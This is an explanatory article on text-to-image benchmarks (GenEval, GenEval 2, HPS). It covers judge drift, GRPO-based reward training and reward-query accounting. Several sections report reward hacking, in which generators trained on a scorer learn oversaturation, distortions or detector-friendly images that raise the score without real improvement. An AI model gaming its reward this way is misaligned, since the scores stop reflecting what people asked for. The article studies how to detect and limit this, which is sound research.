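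Soft-TIFA also scores only what the prompt mentions. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a critic biased toward sunsets guided the training of Qwen-Image-2512. One of the training methods raised the GenEval 2 score from 31.8 to 37.6 while adding unrequested sunset light to more than four fifths of the test images.

The new judge may drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each Qwen model agreed well with people on images from older image generators, but less well on images from generators newer than the Qwen model. Soft-TIFA lost much less agreement, perhaps because a question about one object depends less on how the whole picture looks. Kamath and colleagues still think it "entirely possible" that larger changes in the images will cause the same drift, and they recommend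 repeated audits.

### GenEval 2 scores in late 2026

The table gives headline scores (the geometric mean) from papers dated September to November 2026. In a correction pass, a critic reviews the first image and the model then makes a second one.

| Model | Condition | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | as released | 18.1 | Khan and colleagues |
| FLUX.2-klein | as released | 23.5 | *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* |
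| Qwen-Image-2512 | as released | 31.8 | *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | after four rounds of training | 49.0 | *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | after training, with a correction pass | 46.2 | *UniEvo-VL* |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | after training | 40.4 | *UniEvo-VL* |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | after training, with a correction pass | 50.3 | *UniEvo-VL* |

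The highest score in these papers is 54.7, which Qwen-Image-2512 reached after twelve rounds of the training in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. GenEval 2 is therefore far from saturated, though in a year the top score has risen well past Gemini's 44.6.

Small differences in score mean little here, because the untrained Qwen-Image-2512 scores anywhere from 31.8 to 33.9, depending on the run and on whether the test uses all 800 prompts or half of them. *UniEvo-VL* calls Qwen-Image-2.1 the stronger model but reports a score of only 13.3 before training, so part of the model's large gain may be recovery from a poorly suited setting.

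The absolute score also depends on the judge. The official judge gave Qwen-Image-2512 a score of 31.8 before the four rounds of training and 49.0 after them. InternVL3.5-38B, from a different model family, gave it 48.8 and 62.8. Before training, the two judges' scores differ by 17 points, but they roughly agree on the improvement, which is 17 points with the official judge and 14 with InternVL3.5-38B. That agreement is valuable because the critic used in training belongs to the same Qwen family as the official judge.

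### What GenEval can still measure

GenEval is still useful for evaluating models that fail often. In the audit, it ranked Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and the two Stable Diffusion 3 models in roughly the same order as people did, with a tie between the last two. The differences among the first three were many times larger than most claimed improvements. Kim and colleagues use GenEval this way to track two versions of a network early in training, when both still make many real mistakes.

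GenEval's prompts also remain useful for longer than its detector. A researcher can keep the 553 prompts and have people, or a newer vision-language model, judge the images. *UniEvo-VL* did this with a Gemini model, which rated Qwen-Image-2512's images from 0 to 10 on each task. Single objects got 9.9 and attribute binding 9.8, but counting got 7.9 and position 6.9, so these short prompts can expose weaknesses even in a recent model.

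For strong models, a GenEval score from the original detector is most useful as a warning. A sudden fall after a change to the model is worth investigating, starting with the images picked out by the recorded reasons for failure. A gain of two or three points near the top could come from better images or from images that suit the detector, and a second judge is needed to distinguish the two.

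## What happens when a model is trained on the score that measures it

If a generator is trained to raise its GenEval or HPS score, a higher score can have three explanations. Suppose the training prompts are "a red bench to the left of a blue dog" and thousands like it. The generator may have learned to put colours and objects where a prompt asks for them, which is a real improvement. It may handle benches and dogs but still fail on lamps and cats, which is overfitting to the training prompts. Or it may have learned to produce images that score higher than their quality justifies, which is reward hacking.

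*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy until results on the true objective get worse. A looser definition also includes cases where the reward rises but the images do not improve.

Testing on new prompts can reveal overfitting. If the scorer makes the same mistakes on those prompts, though, detecting reward hacking requires a different judge, ideally people. A single training run can produce real improvement, overfitting and reward hacking together, so evaluators usually need to estimate how much of a gain is real.

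### How GRPO turns scores into training signals

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of G images and the reward scores each one. The program then calculates an advantage for each image:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the denoising steps behind an image more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the standard version, every step on the way to an image gets the same advantage, because the reward scores only the finished image. For each step, training tries to raise

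min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the new model's probability of taking that step divided by the old model's. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so changing the probability further in the favoured direction does not improve the objective. The last term is the KL penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. The table shows two groups of four images with invented HPS v2 scores.

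| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in group A | 27.98 | 27.99 | 28.01 | 28.02 |
| Scores in group B | 26 | 27 | 29 | 30 |
| Advantages in either group | −1.26 | −0.63 | +0.63 | +1.26 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the predicted preference for the best image over the worst is 51% in group A and 98% in group B. But the advantages are identical in both groups, so training gives a nearly even preference the same weight as a strong one.

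*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and blames it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO. Random scoring errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of groups, but a consistent bias adds up. If the scorer always gives slightly more saturated images an extra 0.02 points, every group of near-identical images pushes the generator towards saturation.

The problem can get worse as training goes on, because the images in a group become more alike. In one run reported in *HPSv3++*, the standard deviation of version 3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

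With an all-or-nothing reward, a rare success has a large effect. If one image in a group of 24 is correct, its advantage is about +4.8 and each of the others gets about −0.2. If all 24 pass or all 24 fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

### Training on GenEval

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. GRPO needs randomness, so they added noise at each step of the sampler:

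x(t + Δt) = x(t) + [v + (σ²/2t) × (x(t) + (1 − t)v)] × Δt + σ√|Δt| × fresh noise

Here v is the velocity the network predicts, and Δt is negative because generation runs from t = 1 to t = 0. When σ = 0, this is the ordinary sampler. The term with σ² compensates for the fresh noise, so the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same.

In an experiment on drawing text, too little fresh noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images, and training failed. The noise also makes the KL penalty easy to compute, because at each step the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the tuned and original models' velocities.

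Liu and colleagues generated training prompts with GenEval's scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of the objects. The model therefore never trained on the 553 test prompts, but its training prompts used the same templates, and the same detector scored its images. The training set had more prompts for tasks the model did poorly on, with seven position prompts and five counting prompts for every colour prompt.

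The reward gave partial credit, unlike the GenEval score. For a counting prompt it was

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so a picture with two dogs instead of three earned 0.67. For position and colour prompts, the right number of objects earned part of the reward, and the right position or colour earned the rest.

The table gives the GenEval scores before and after training with a KL penalty, in percent.

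| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98 | 100 |
| Two object | 78 | 99 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 |
| Colours | 81 | 92 |
| Position | 24 | 99 |
| Attribute binding | 52 | 86 |
| Overall | 63 | 95 |

A run without the KL penalty also reached 95%. To compare image quality, Liu and colleagues generated images from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, and scored them with several automatic measures. One of these, DeQA, is a vision-language model that rates distortion and damaged textures. Higher scores are better on all four measures below.

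| Measure | Original model | Trained without KL penalty | Trained with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |

The two trained models have the same GenEval score, but one makes much worse pictures. GenEval doesn't measure this difference, because a picture of a badly distorted dog passes if the detector still recognises the dog.

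Overfitting to the prompts explains little of the gain. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, its score rose from 64% to 90%. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though the score for textures fell slightly. The tests with new objects and higher counts used GenEval-style checks, so they are better evidence against overfitting than against reward hacking.

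### Do the highest GenEval scores partly reflect the detector?

In the 2025 audit, GenEval passed 82.1% of the images that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made from rewritten prompts, while people judged 96.7% of them correct. This suggests that a trained model scoring 95% or more has learned to make images that suit the detector as well as images that are correct. This is an inference, because the audit included none of the GenEval-trained models discussed here.

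If the detector rejects about one correct image in seven, as it did for Gemini, even a generator that never made a mistake would score only about 85%. To score 95%, a model must produce images that the detector misjudges much less often.

The reward also encourages such images directly. Suppose two pictures in a group both show a correct dining table, but the detector mistakes one of the tables for a bench. That picture gets a lower advantage, so the generator learns to draw tables more like those in the detector's training photographs.

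Training a model on its GenEval score could be fairly harmless if it only made objects clearer and put more space between them. It could also narrow the range of viewpoints and styles, or teach the model to make images that the object detector accepts even though they don't match the prompt.

GenEval 2 offers a partial check because it uses a different judge and covers a wider range of objects. Khan and colleagues tested several trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on it. Their own version used DeFlowCritic, a reward model trained on GenEval-style prompts but without GenEval's detector. To save time, the last three versions in the table were trained without a KL penalty or guidance.

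| Training reward | GenEval 2 | HPS v3 | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 6.66 | 5.51 |
| GenEval, with KL penalty and guidance | 23.4 | 7.13 | 5.41 |
| GenEval | 22.7 | 4.45 | 5.17 |
| GenEval and Aesthetic Score | 12.5 | 6.89 | 6.91 |
| DeFlowCritic | 21.4 | 8.07 | 5.66 |

Training on GenEval alone raised the GenEval 2 score by about five points. GenEval 2 uses a different judge, so this gain should have largely disappeared if the model had mostly learned the quirks of GenEval's detector. At least part of the improvement is therefore real. In the faster setup, the model trained on GenEval's detector scored slightly higher on GenEval 2 than the one trained on DeFlowCritic, and neither had trained on the GenEval 2 judge.

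These results don't show how far a GenEval score of 95% is from the true figure, because GenEval 2 has harder prompts and its score isn't a percentage of correct images. A direct test would have people judge a trained model's images for the original 553 prompts. If they accepted 97%, the model would have learned to draw correct images in a way the detector recognizes, whereas 85% would mean that GenEval had counted some incorrect images as correct.

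### Training on HPS v2

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2 with 5,000 prompts and groups of eight images. The reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation. This fits the earlier finding that HPS v2 tends to score a photograph higher when its saturation is increased.

They also trained FLUX.1-dev using the sum of HPS v2 and CLIP scores as the reward, and using their own method, Pref-GRPO, which rewards an image for winning comparisons with others in its group. The table includes results on UniGenBench, their benchmark of 600 prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements.

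| Measure | Original model | HPS v2 | HPS v2 and CLIP | Pref-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (%) | 62.9 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 70.5 |
| UniGenBench (%) | 61.3 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 69.5 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.61 | 23.02 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.25 | 6.52 |

Training on HPS v2 made prompt compliance worse. The GenEval score for counting fell from 71.6% to 62.8%, and attribute binding fell from 42.3% to 34.8%. The overall GenEval score fell by 3.6 points, which could partly be chance, but scores on two other compliance benchmarks, UniGenBench and T2I-CompBench, also fell.

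PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score all rose, even though the model had not been trained on them. A paper that reported only these three would have presented the model as an improvement.

### Distorted images under every reward

Hong and colleagues compared several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it on four rewards:

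- HPS, for which they cite the version 2 paper
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training the smaller model on a single reward raised the scores most like that reward and lowered others. Training on HPS raised the Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for objects and prompt match, and it produced vivid, oversaturated colours. This model's metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM raised the object and prompt-match scores but lowered HPS and the Aesthetic Score, and it produced simple scenes centred on the objects. Training on the combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

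All four rewards also led to distorted images, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly distorted image. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%), no better than guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because it recognised the objects in both. ImageReward was more accurate, at 68%.

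If a reward gives clean and distorted images the same score, training on it does not discourage distortions. If the distorted images also have brighter colours, training on HPS may even favour them.

The effect of HPS training depended on the starting model. After HPS training, GPT-4o gave the smaller model higher scores for prompt consistency and realism on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. For the larger model, consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475, while the aesthetic score rose from 0.553 to 0.653. The smaller model may have had more faults that HPS training could help fix. The ratings come from a language model rather than people, and they cover only two sizes of one generator.

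### Versions 3 and HPSv3++ as rewards

Ma and colleagues used DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image generators, to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations on each of four rewards: ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPS v3. All four made the pictures more attractive, but the model trained on HPS v2 often added meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and decorative spots of light. The model trained on HPS v3 did so less often and produced more natural colours.

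This comparison consists of example images chosen by v3's developers, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is. A related test used v3 and other scorers to select images over several rounds, and human judges compared the results. Across 100 prompts, the judges preferred the images selected with v3 to those selected with ImageReward 87% of the time. That is good evidence that v3 works well for selecting images, but selection optimizes for the score less strongly than training does.

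*HPSv3++* reports training Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO twice with the same settings, once on HPSv3 and once on HPSv3++. Twelve annotators compared the two models' images on 100 prompts, choosing the image that matched the prompt better and looked better overall. They preferred the image from the model trained on HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time.

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error would be only about eight points even if the 100 prompts were the only independent observations. But the study didn't include the original Qwen-Image, so it can't show whether training on either reward improved the model.

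The aggressive training settings may also have widened the gap. *HPSv3++* acknowledges that both rewards are more prone to hacking under such settings. With gentler settings, the differences between the images were harder to see.

The same paper tracks FLUX.1-dev during training. The paper's GenEval values are much higher than usual (0.87 for the original Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 0.55 elsewhere), so only changes within a run are informative. With HPS v3 as the reward, the GenEval score rose from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200, then fell to 0.825 by step 500. The HPS v2 score rose throughout, from 27.7 to 32.9.

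With HPSv3++ as the reward, the GenEval score rose to 0.903. But the CLIP score, which measures how well the images match the text, fell from 0.271 to 0.246, a larger drop than with v3. HPSv3++ therefore seems to be a better reward than v3 on some measures, but it's unclear whether prompt compliance improved.

### What makes a held-out evaluator useful

A held-out evaluator is only useful if its mistakes differ from those of the reward. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are separate models, but they were trained on similar human choices, and HPS v3 was trained on some of the data used to train the other two. If people tended to choose vivid colours throughout this data, all three scorers may reward saturation.

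Agreement among these scorers is therefore weak evidence of improvement. When FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPS v2, its scores from three other scorers rose while compliance fell. When it was trained on HPS v3, its HPS v2 score kept rising after its GenEval score had started to fall.

Liu and colleagues found another problem when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a KL penalty. All their quality measures improved, which they attribute to overlap between PickScore and those measures. But the images had converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost the same picture. A score for a single image can't detect this, because each image may be good on its own. Detecting it requires comparing several images for the same prompt.

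The most useful check measures something the reward leaves out. A model trained on HPS could be tested on GenEval, GenEval 2 or another compliance test, while a preference score is more informative for a model trained on GenEval. In Khan and colleagues' results, HPS v3 fell from 6.66 to 4.45 in the faster GenEval training, while the GenEval 2 score rose. Neither kind of check replaces human judges, who can notice faults that no one designed a score to detect.

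### Ways to limit reward hacking

Strong evidence supports the KL penalty. In Liu and colleagues' GenEval experiment, it prevented almost all of the loss in DeQA without lowering the final GenEval score. In their PickScore experiment, it preserved variety and reduced the final PickScore only from 23.41 to 23.31. However, the penalty slows training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. It also penalises any move away from the original model, whether the change is good or bad.

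Early stopping ends training before the images deteriorate, but it usually means accepting a lower reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model trained with a KL penalty eventually reached the same high reward as the model trained without one, with its image quality intact. Early stopping also requires a signal other than the reward, because in the HPS v2 run the reward was still rising when the images collapsed. If a researcher uses GenEval to decide when to stop, GenEval is no longer a held-out evaluator for that model.

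Combining rewards helps when each penalises the shortcuts that raise the other. Adding CLIP to HPS v2 raised the GenEval score of FLUX.1-dev from 59.3% to 64.9%, although some oversaturation remained. For the larger Janus-Pro model, HPS and the detector together gave an overall WISE score of 0.516, compared with 0.451 for HPS alone and 0.469 for the detector alone. But a poorly chosen combination can be worse than a single reward. When Khan and colleagues added an aesthetic reward to GenEval, the GenEval 2 score fell to 12.5, below the original model's 18.1, apparently because the generator could raise its reward more easily by improving how images looked than by following the prompt.

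Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This method had the best results in Wang and colleagues' tests, and it still did well when they reversed a random 10% of the comparisons. This shows that it can tolerate random errors, but a consistent bias in the vision-language model could still distort the rewards.

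Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the wider spread of win rates, but the advantage formula divides by the spread, so a wider spread alone does not increase the advantages. In the example with four images, converting the scores to win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 for both groups. The near-identical images in group A still produce a training signal as large as the other group's. Win rates do limit the effect of one extreme score, and a judge that sees two images together may make better decisions about close pairs.

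The paper's own control experiment suggests that the choice of judge matters more than converting scores into win rates. The experiment converted scores from UnifiedReward, a model that scores images one at a time, into win rates. In the paper's examples, this greatly reduced a drift towards dark images, but it raised the GenEval score only from 67.3% to 68.1%. Using a judge that compares images directly raised it to 70.5%. However, that judge has to make 28 comparisons for a group of eight images, instead of giving eight separate scores.

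One remedy is to improve the reward model. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward by refining the question they ask a general vision-language model about visible distortions, using about 200 labelled images. It gave the clean image the higher score in 161 of their 202 pairs. When they added it to HPS for the larger Janus-Pro model, realism on WISE rose from 0.475 to 0.661, compared with 0.547 for the original model. Consistency with the prompt recovered only to 0.426, still slightly below the original model's score.

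DeFlowCritic is designed to reward both compliance with the prompt and image quality. Khan and colleagues generated reference images with GPT-Image-1.5 and discarded the 25–30% with mistakes, visible faults or unwanted styles, which left about 5,000. They paired each image with its correct prompt and several altered ones. For an image of a pink cat and yellow scissors, changing one colour in the prompt lowers the target score from 1 to 0.75, and changing both lowers it to 0.5. Because the reference images all look good, the critic also learns to give higher scores to images like them.

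The critic scores partly denoised images, so training can give different denoising steps different advantages. The model trained with this critic had the highest HPS v3 score in Khan and colleagues' comparison, although its training did not use HPS v3. It scored two points lower on GenEval 2 than the model trained on GenEval with a KL penalty, which was slower to train. Since all the reference images came from one generator, the critic may also have learned that generator's style.

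## What a reward query is and how to count the queries each method spends

A reward query is one use of the reward to score a generated image against a prompt. Scoring eight images for one prompt takes eight queries, even if the scorer processes them in a single batch, and scoring one image against two prompts takes two. Two training runs can reach the same HPS after scoring very different numbers of images, so one way to compare them fairly is to give each the same number of queries.

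For methods that generate and score images as they train, such as GRPO, the count is

reward queries = iterations × prompts per iteration × images per prompt

*PRDP*, named after a training method called proximal reward difference prediction, reports training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the Aesthetic Score for 250 epochs. An epoch here is one round of generating images, scoring them and updating the model. Each epoch used 512 queries, so the run used 128,000 in total.

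### Updates, denoising steps, GPU-hours and labels

A training step is one update of the generator's weights, and a program can make several updates from the same scores. PRDP's small-scale setting runs for 100 epochs, with 512 queries (32 prompts with 16 images each) and ten updates per epoch. Its large-scale setting runs for 1,000 epochs, with 512 queries (64 prompts with eight images each) and one update per epoch. Both settings make 1,000 updates, but the small one uses 51,200 queries and the large one uses 512,000.

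Denoising steps measure the work of generating images. PRDP takes 50 steps per image, so its 128,000 queries required about 6.4 million steps, not counting the computation for updating the weights. At ten steps per image, the same number of queries would require 1.28 million. GPU-hours cover generation, scoring and updates together, but they also depend on the chip and on how efficient the code is.

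A human label is a person's judgement of an image or a pair of images. HPS v2 was trained on about 798,000 labels. Everyone who uses the scorer relies on this same set, and a new query adds no labels. If people score the images during training, each rating is both a label and a query.

Two methods can make the same total number of queries but divide them differently among prompts. In a test on about 100,000 prompts, PRDP and an older policy-gradient method, DDPO, each made 512 queries per epoch for 1,000 epochs, an average of about five scored images per prompt. PRDP scored eight images for a prompt at a time, while DDPO scored one. *PRDP* suggests that DDPO became unstable because it could not estimate the average reward for each prompt from so few scattered scores.

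### Counting rules for each kind of method

| Method | What to count |
|---|---|
| Policy gradients, including GRPO | Every image the reward scores during training |
| Ranked pairs from a scorer | Every image scored to build the pairs (training adds none) |
| Ranked pairs from people | No queries to a scorer, but every human judgement |
| Backpropagation through the reward | Every scoring, with a note that it also returns a gradient |
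| Training on a learned substitute | Every scoring by the original reward, none by the substitute |
| Guidance by the reward during generation | Every candidate the reward scores on the way to an image |
| Best-of-N | N for every image delivered |

Queries are easy to undercount for ranked-pair methods such as Diffusion-DPO, because the training loop makes none. But if HPS v2 ranked the pairs beforehand, building 10,000 pairs from two images each took 20,000 queries. Generating eight images per prompt and keeping the best and worst would have taken 80,000 queries for the same number of pairs.

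PRDP also learns from pairs, but it forms them during training. For two images a and b with the same prompt, it adjusts the generator towards

log[p(a)/p₀(a)] − log[p(b)/p₀(b)] = (reward of a − reward of b) / β

where p is the tuned model's probability of the denoising steps that led to the image, p₀ is the original model's, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A group of 16 images contains 120 pairs but needs only 16 queries, because each score appears in 15 pairs. For a pairwise judge like Pref-GRPO's, which would need all 120 comparisons, the number of comparisons is the more useful figure.

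### Queries that return a gradient

An ordinary query to HPS v2 returns one number. Backpropagating through the scorer also gives a derivative for each of the 150,528 colour values in its 224 × 224 input image. Together, these derivatives give a direction in which to change the image, though they are not independent facts about human taste. A policy-gradient method has to estimate that direction by comparing many scored images.

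This is why *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* calls the approach "sample-efficient". Its runs last 250 or 300 iterations with a batch size of 64. If each batch contains 64 images and the reward scores each one once, a run uses 16,000 or 19,200 queries, roughly a seventh of the 128,000 in the PRDP run. The experiments use different generators and rewards, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The approach needs more memory, however, because the program must keep the network's intermediate results for every denoising step it differentiates through.

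A GenEval query returns only a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information and no gradient. An HPS query that also returns a gradient provides far more information, but each counts as one query.

Some backpropagation methods make more than one query per image. DRaFT-LV adds several different samples of noise to an almost finished image, scores each result, and averages the reward's gradient over them, so each result counts as one query. ReFL stops partway through generation and scores a prediction of the finished image. This also counts as a query, because the reward model runs the same computation as it would on a finished image.

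Methods that guide a frozen generator can use far more queries. *Flow-Direct* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Evolvable, which samples several candidates at each denoising step, scores them and steers towards the better ones. Scoring four candidates at each of 50 steps would take 200 queries for a single image.

### Reusing scored images

GRPO normally discards its images after each iteration. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead saves the highest-scoring image from a group, along with its reward and the denoising path that led to it. It keeps at most one image per prompt and gradually lowers the saved rewards so that newer images replace older ones. When a later group includes a saved image, the program generates and scores one fewer image.

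With groups of 24, including a saved image in a quarter of the groups would avoid only about 1% of the queries in each iteration. The larger saving comes from needing fewer iterations. Zhang and colleagues' method matched the final performance of Flow-GRPO in 34.2% of the training steps on average, so it would use about a third of the queries if both methods score similar numbers of images per step.

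The program reruns the last few denoising steps of a saved path with the current model, because the correction for using an older model's images becomes numerically unstable at low noise. This complicates the query count because the rerun can change the image slightly. Scoring the changed image uses another query. Keeping the old reward avoids that query, but the reward was computed for a slightly different image.

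Tan and colleagues take reuse further by storing every scored image and using the whole collection to steer new images towards the high-scoring ones. The generator can then make more images for the same goal without new queries. The queries that built the collection still count towards the total, though a user who makes thousands of images can average them over all those images.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) steers one generator using the difference between another model's original and tuned versions. The steering itself uses no reward queries, but it benefits from the queries used to tune the other model. A count that excludes those queries is accurate for someone who already has the tuned model, but too low for someone starting from nothing.

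### A learned substitute for the reward

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, designed their method, SEIKO, around a fixed query budget. They argue that earlier work had concentrated on saving computation, although feedback can be the expensive part, as when the reward is a laboratory experiment or a person's judgement. SEIKO works in rounds:

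1. The current generator makes new images, and the true reward scores them.
2. The program fits a substitute reward to all the scores collected so far, and estimates how uncertain the substitute is about different kinds of image.
3. It tunes the generator on the substitute, with no queries to the true reward.

In the third step, the generator is trained to raise

average of (substitute reward + uncertainty) − α × KL(new ‖ original) − β × KL(new ‖ previous round)

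Adding the uncertainty pushes the generator toward images unlike those already scored, where the substitute may underestimate the reward. The KL terms keep the generator close to the original model and to the model from the previous round, so that it doesn't waste queries on images that look like noise.

In the image experiment, the four rounds used 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 queries, or 15,360 in total. With the Aesthetic Score as the true reward, SEIKO reached 8.17, compared with 6.13 for a policy-gradient method with the same number of queries. The Aesthetic Score is a small network on top of CLIP's output, so it may be easier to imitate than a person or a large vision-language model.

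Uehara and colleagues also prove a limit on how far SEIKO's average result can fall short of any chosen competitor. If the true reward is a linear function of d known features, the limit shrinks roughly as d/√K over K rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds of feedback.

*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) uses a substitute reward to provide gradients when the true reward can't. Its experiments include ImageReward, which is differentiable, but all the methods compared on ImageReward use only its scores, not its gradients, so each query gives every method the same kind of information.

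In both cases, scoring with the substitute doesn't count as a reward query, but it does take computation. A method can therefore make few reward queries and still be slow.

### Several rewards, stored scores and trial runs

A combined reward can give two different totals. In another large-scale run, *PRDP* scored each image by

10 × PickScore + 2 × HPS v2 + 0.05 × Aesthetic Score

Over 1,000 epochs of 512 images each, a method makes 512,000 queries to the combined reward, and the three reward models compute 1,536,000 scores. The first total is the number of times the generator received feedback, while the second more closely reflects the compute used for scoring. If one reward model needs much more compute than the others, a separate count for each is clearer than either total.

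Reusing a stored score does not count as a new query when the reward always gives the same answer for the same image and prompt. PRDP's small-scale setting depends on this, since it makes ten updates from each set of 512 scores. A person or a language model that samples its answers may answer differently the second time, so asking again provides new information and counts as a new query.

Queries used in trial runs are the easiest to leave out of the count. *PRDP* compares three values of β on the Aesthetic Score, and only the largest improved that score without lowering HPS v2. If each run lasted 250 epochs, a researcher who tried all three to find that value would have used 384,000 queries, not 128,000. HPS v2 would also have helped to choose the model, so it would no longer be a held-out evaluator.

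Choosing a checkpoint can also take many queries. PRDP evaluated its models on 64 images for each of 45 prompts, or 2,880 images. Scoring that many with the reward every ten epochs to choose among 25 checkpoints would add 72,000 queries to the original 128,000. A final evaluation that doesn't affect any decision shouldn't count toward the method's query budget.

Query counts leave out some tuning. To avoid reward hacking, the two-step study adjusted all the methods it compared partly by looking at the images, which is human feedback even though nobody recorded a score.

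### Best-of-N as the baseline

Best-of-N needs no training, which makes it the natural baseline, but it uses N queries for every image it delivers. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain over a single image is

gain = σ × N × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve below z. The table gives the gain for three values of N, and the number of images that 128,000 queries would cover.

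| N | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Images from 128,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 32,000 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8,000 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2,000 |

Each fourfold increase in N adds less than the one before. The gain also depends on how much scores vary among images for the same prompt. *HPSv3++* reports a standard deviation of 1.07 points on HPS v3 at the start of one training run and 0.82 later in that run. Best-of-16 would add about 1.9 points at the first value and about 1.5 at the second.

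At N = 16, best-of-N uses as many reward queries to produce 8,000 images as the PRDP run uses in training. The trained model needs no further queries, while best-of-16 needs 16 for every image, so a service that delivers a million images would use 16 million. But generating four images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts would take only 35,392 queries with best-of-16, far fewer than training. A small test set therefore makes best-of-N appear to need fewer queries, relative to training, than it would in regular use.

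A trained model and best-of-16 can use the same number of reward queries and still produce images of different quality. The trained model's average reward may be higher or lower than that of best-of-16, and its images may have changed in ways the reward doesn't measure.

In published GenEval results, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passed 24% of the position checks before Flow-GRPO training. If every position prompt had a 24% chance of passing, best-of-4 would pass 67% and best-of-16 about 99%, which is also the trained model's score. Some prompts probably pass much less often, and best-of-16 would help less with those. A program can stop at the first image that passes, which in this example would take about four queries on average, not 16. It is then fairer to count the queries actually made than the maximum allowed.

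A larger N can also make the results worse, because the selection increasingly favours outputs that the scorer overrates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study language models and measure resource use by the number of samples drawn. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, as long as the learned reward usually agrees with the true one about which of two typical outputs is better. Their proof doesn't assume that the outputs are text, so the same reasoning should apply to images.

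### Matching queries or matching compute

Matching query counts matters most when each query costs money or takes someone's time. Tan and colleagues used Gemini to rate how well images matched a difficult prompt about seven coloured apples in a circle around a glass one. Each query cost $0.002611, so budgets of 200, 400 and 800 queries cost $0.52, $1.04 and $2.09. At that price, the 128,000 queries of the PRDP run would cost about $334.

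Human judgements cost much more. Ghosh and colleagues paid about 60 cents per annotation in GenEval's human study, and at that rate 128,000 judgements would cost about $77,000. Their annotators answered several questions about each image, so a simple rating would be cheaper, but still far more expensive than a Gemini query. When people provide the reward, a method that needs half as many queries is worth using even if it takes several times as much computation.

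Query counts are also practical because anyone can work them out from a paper's settings, and they don't depend on how fast the GPU is.

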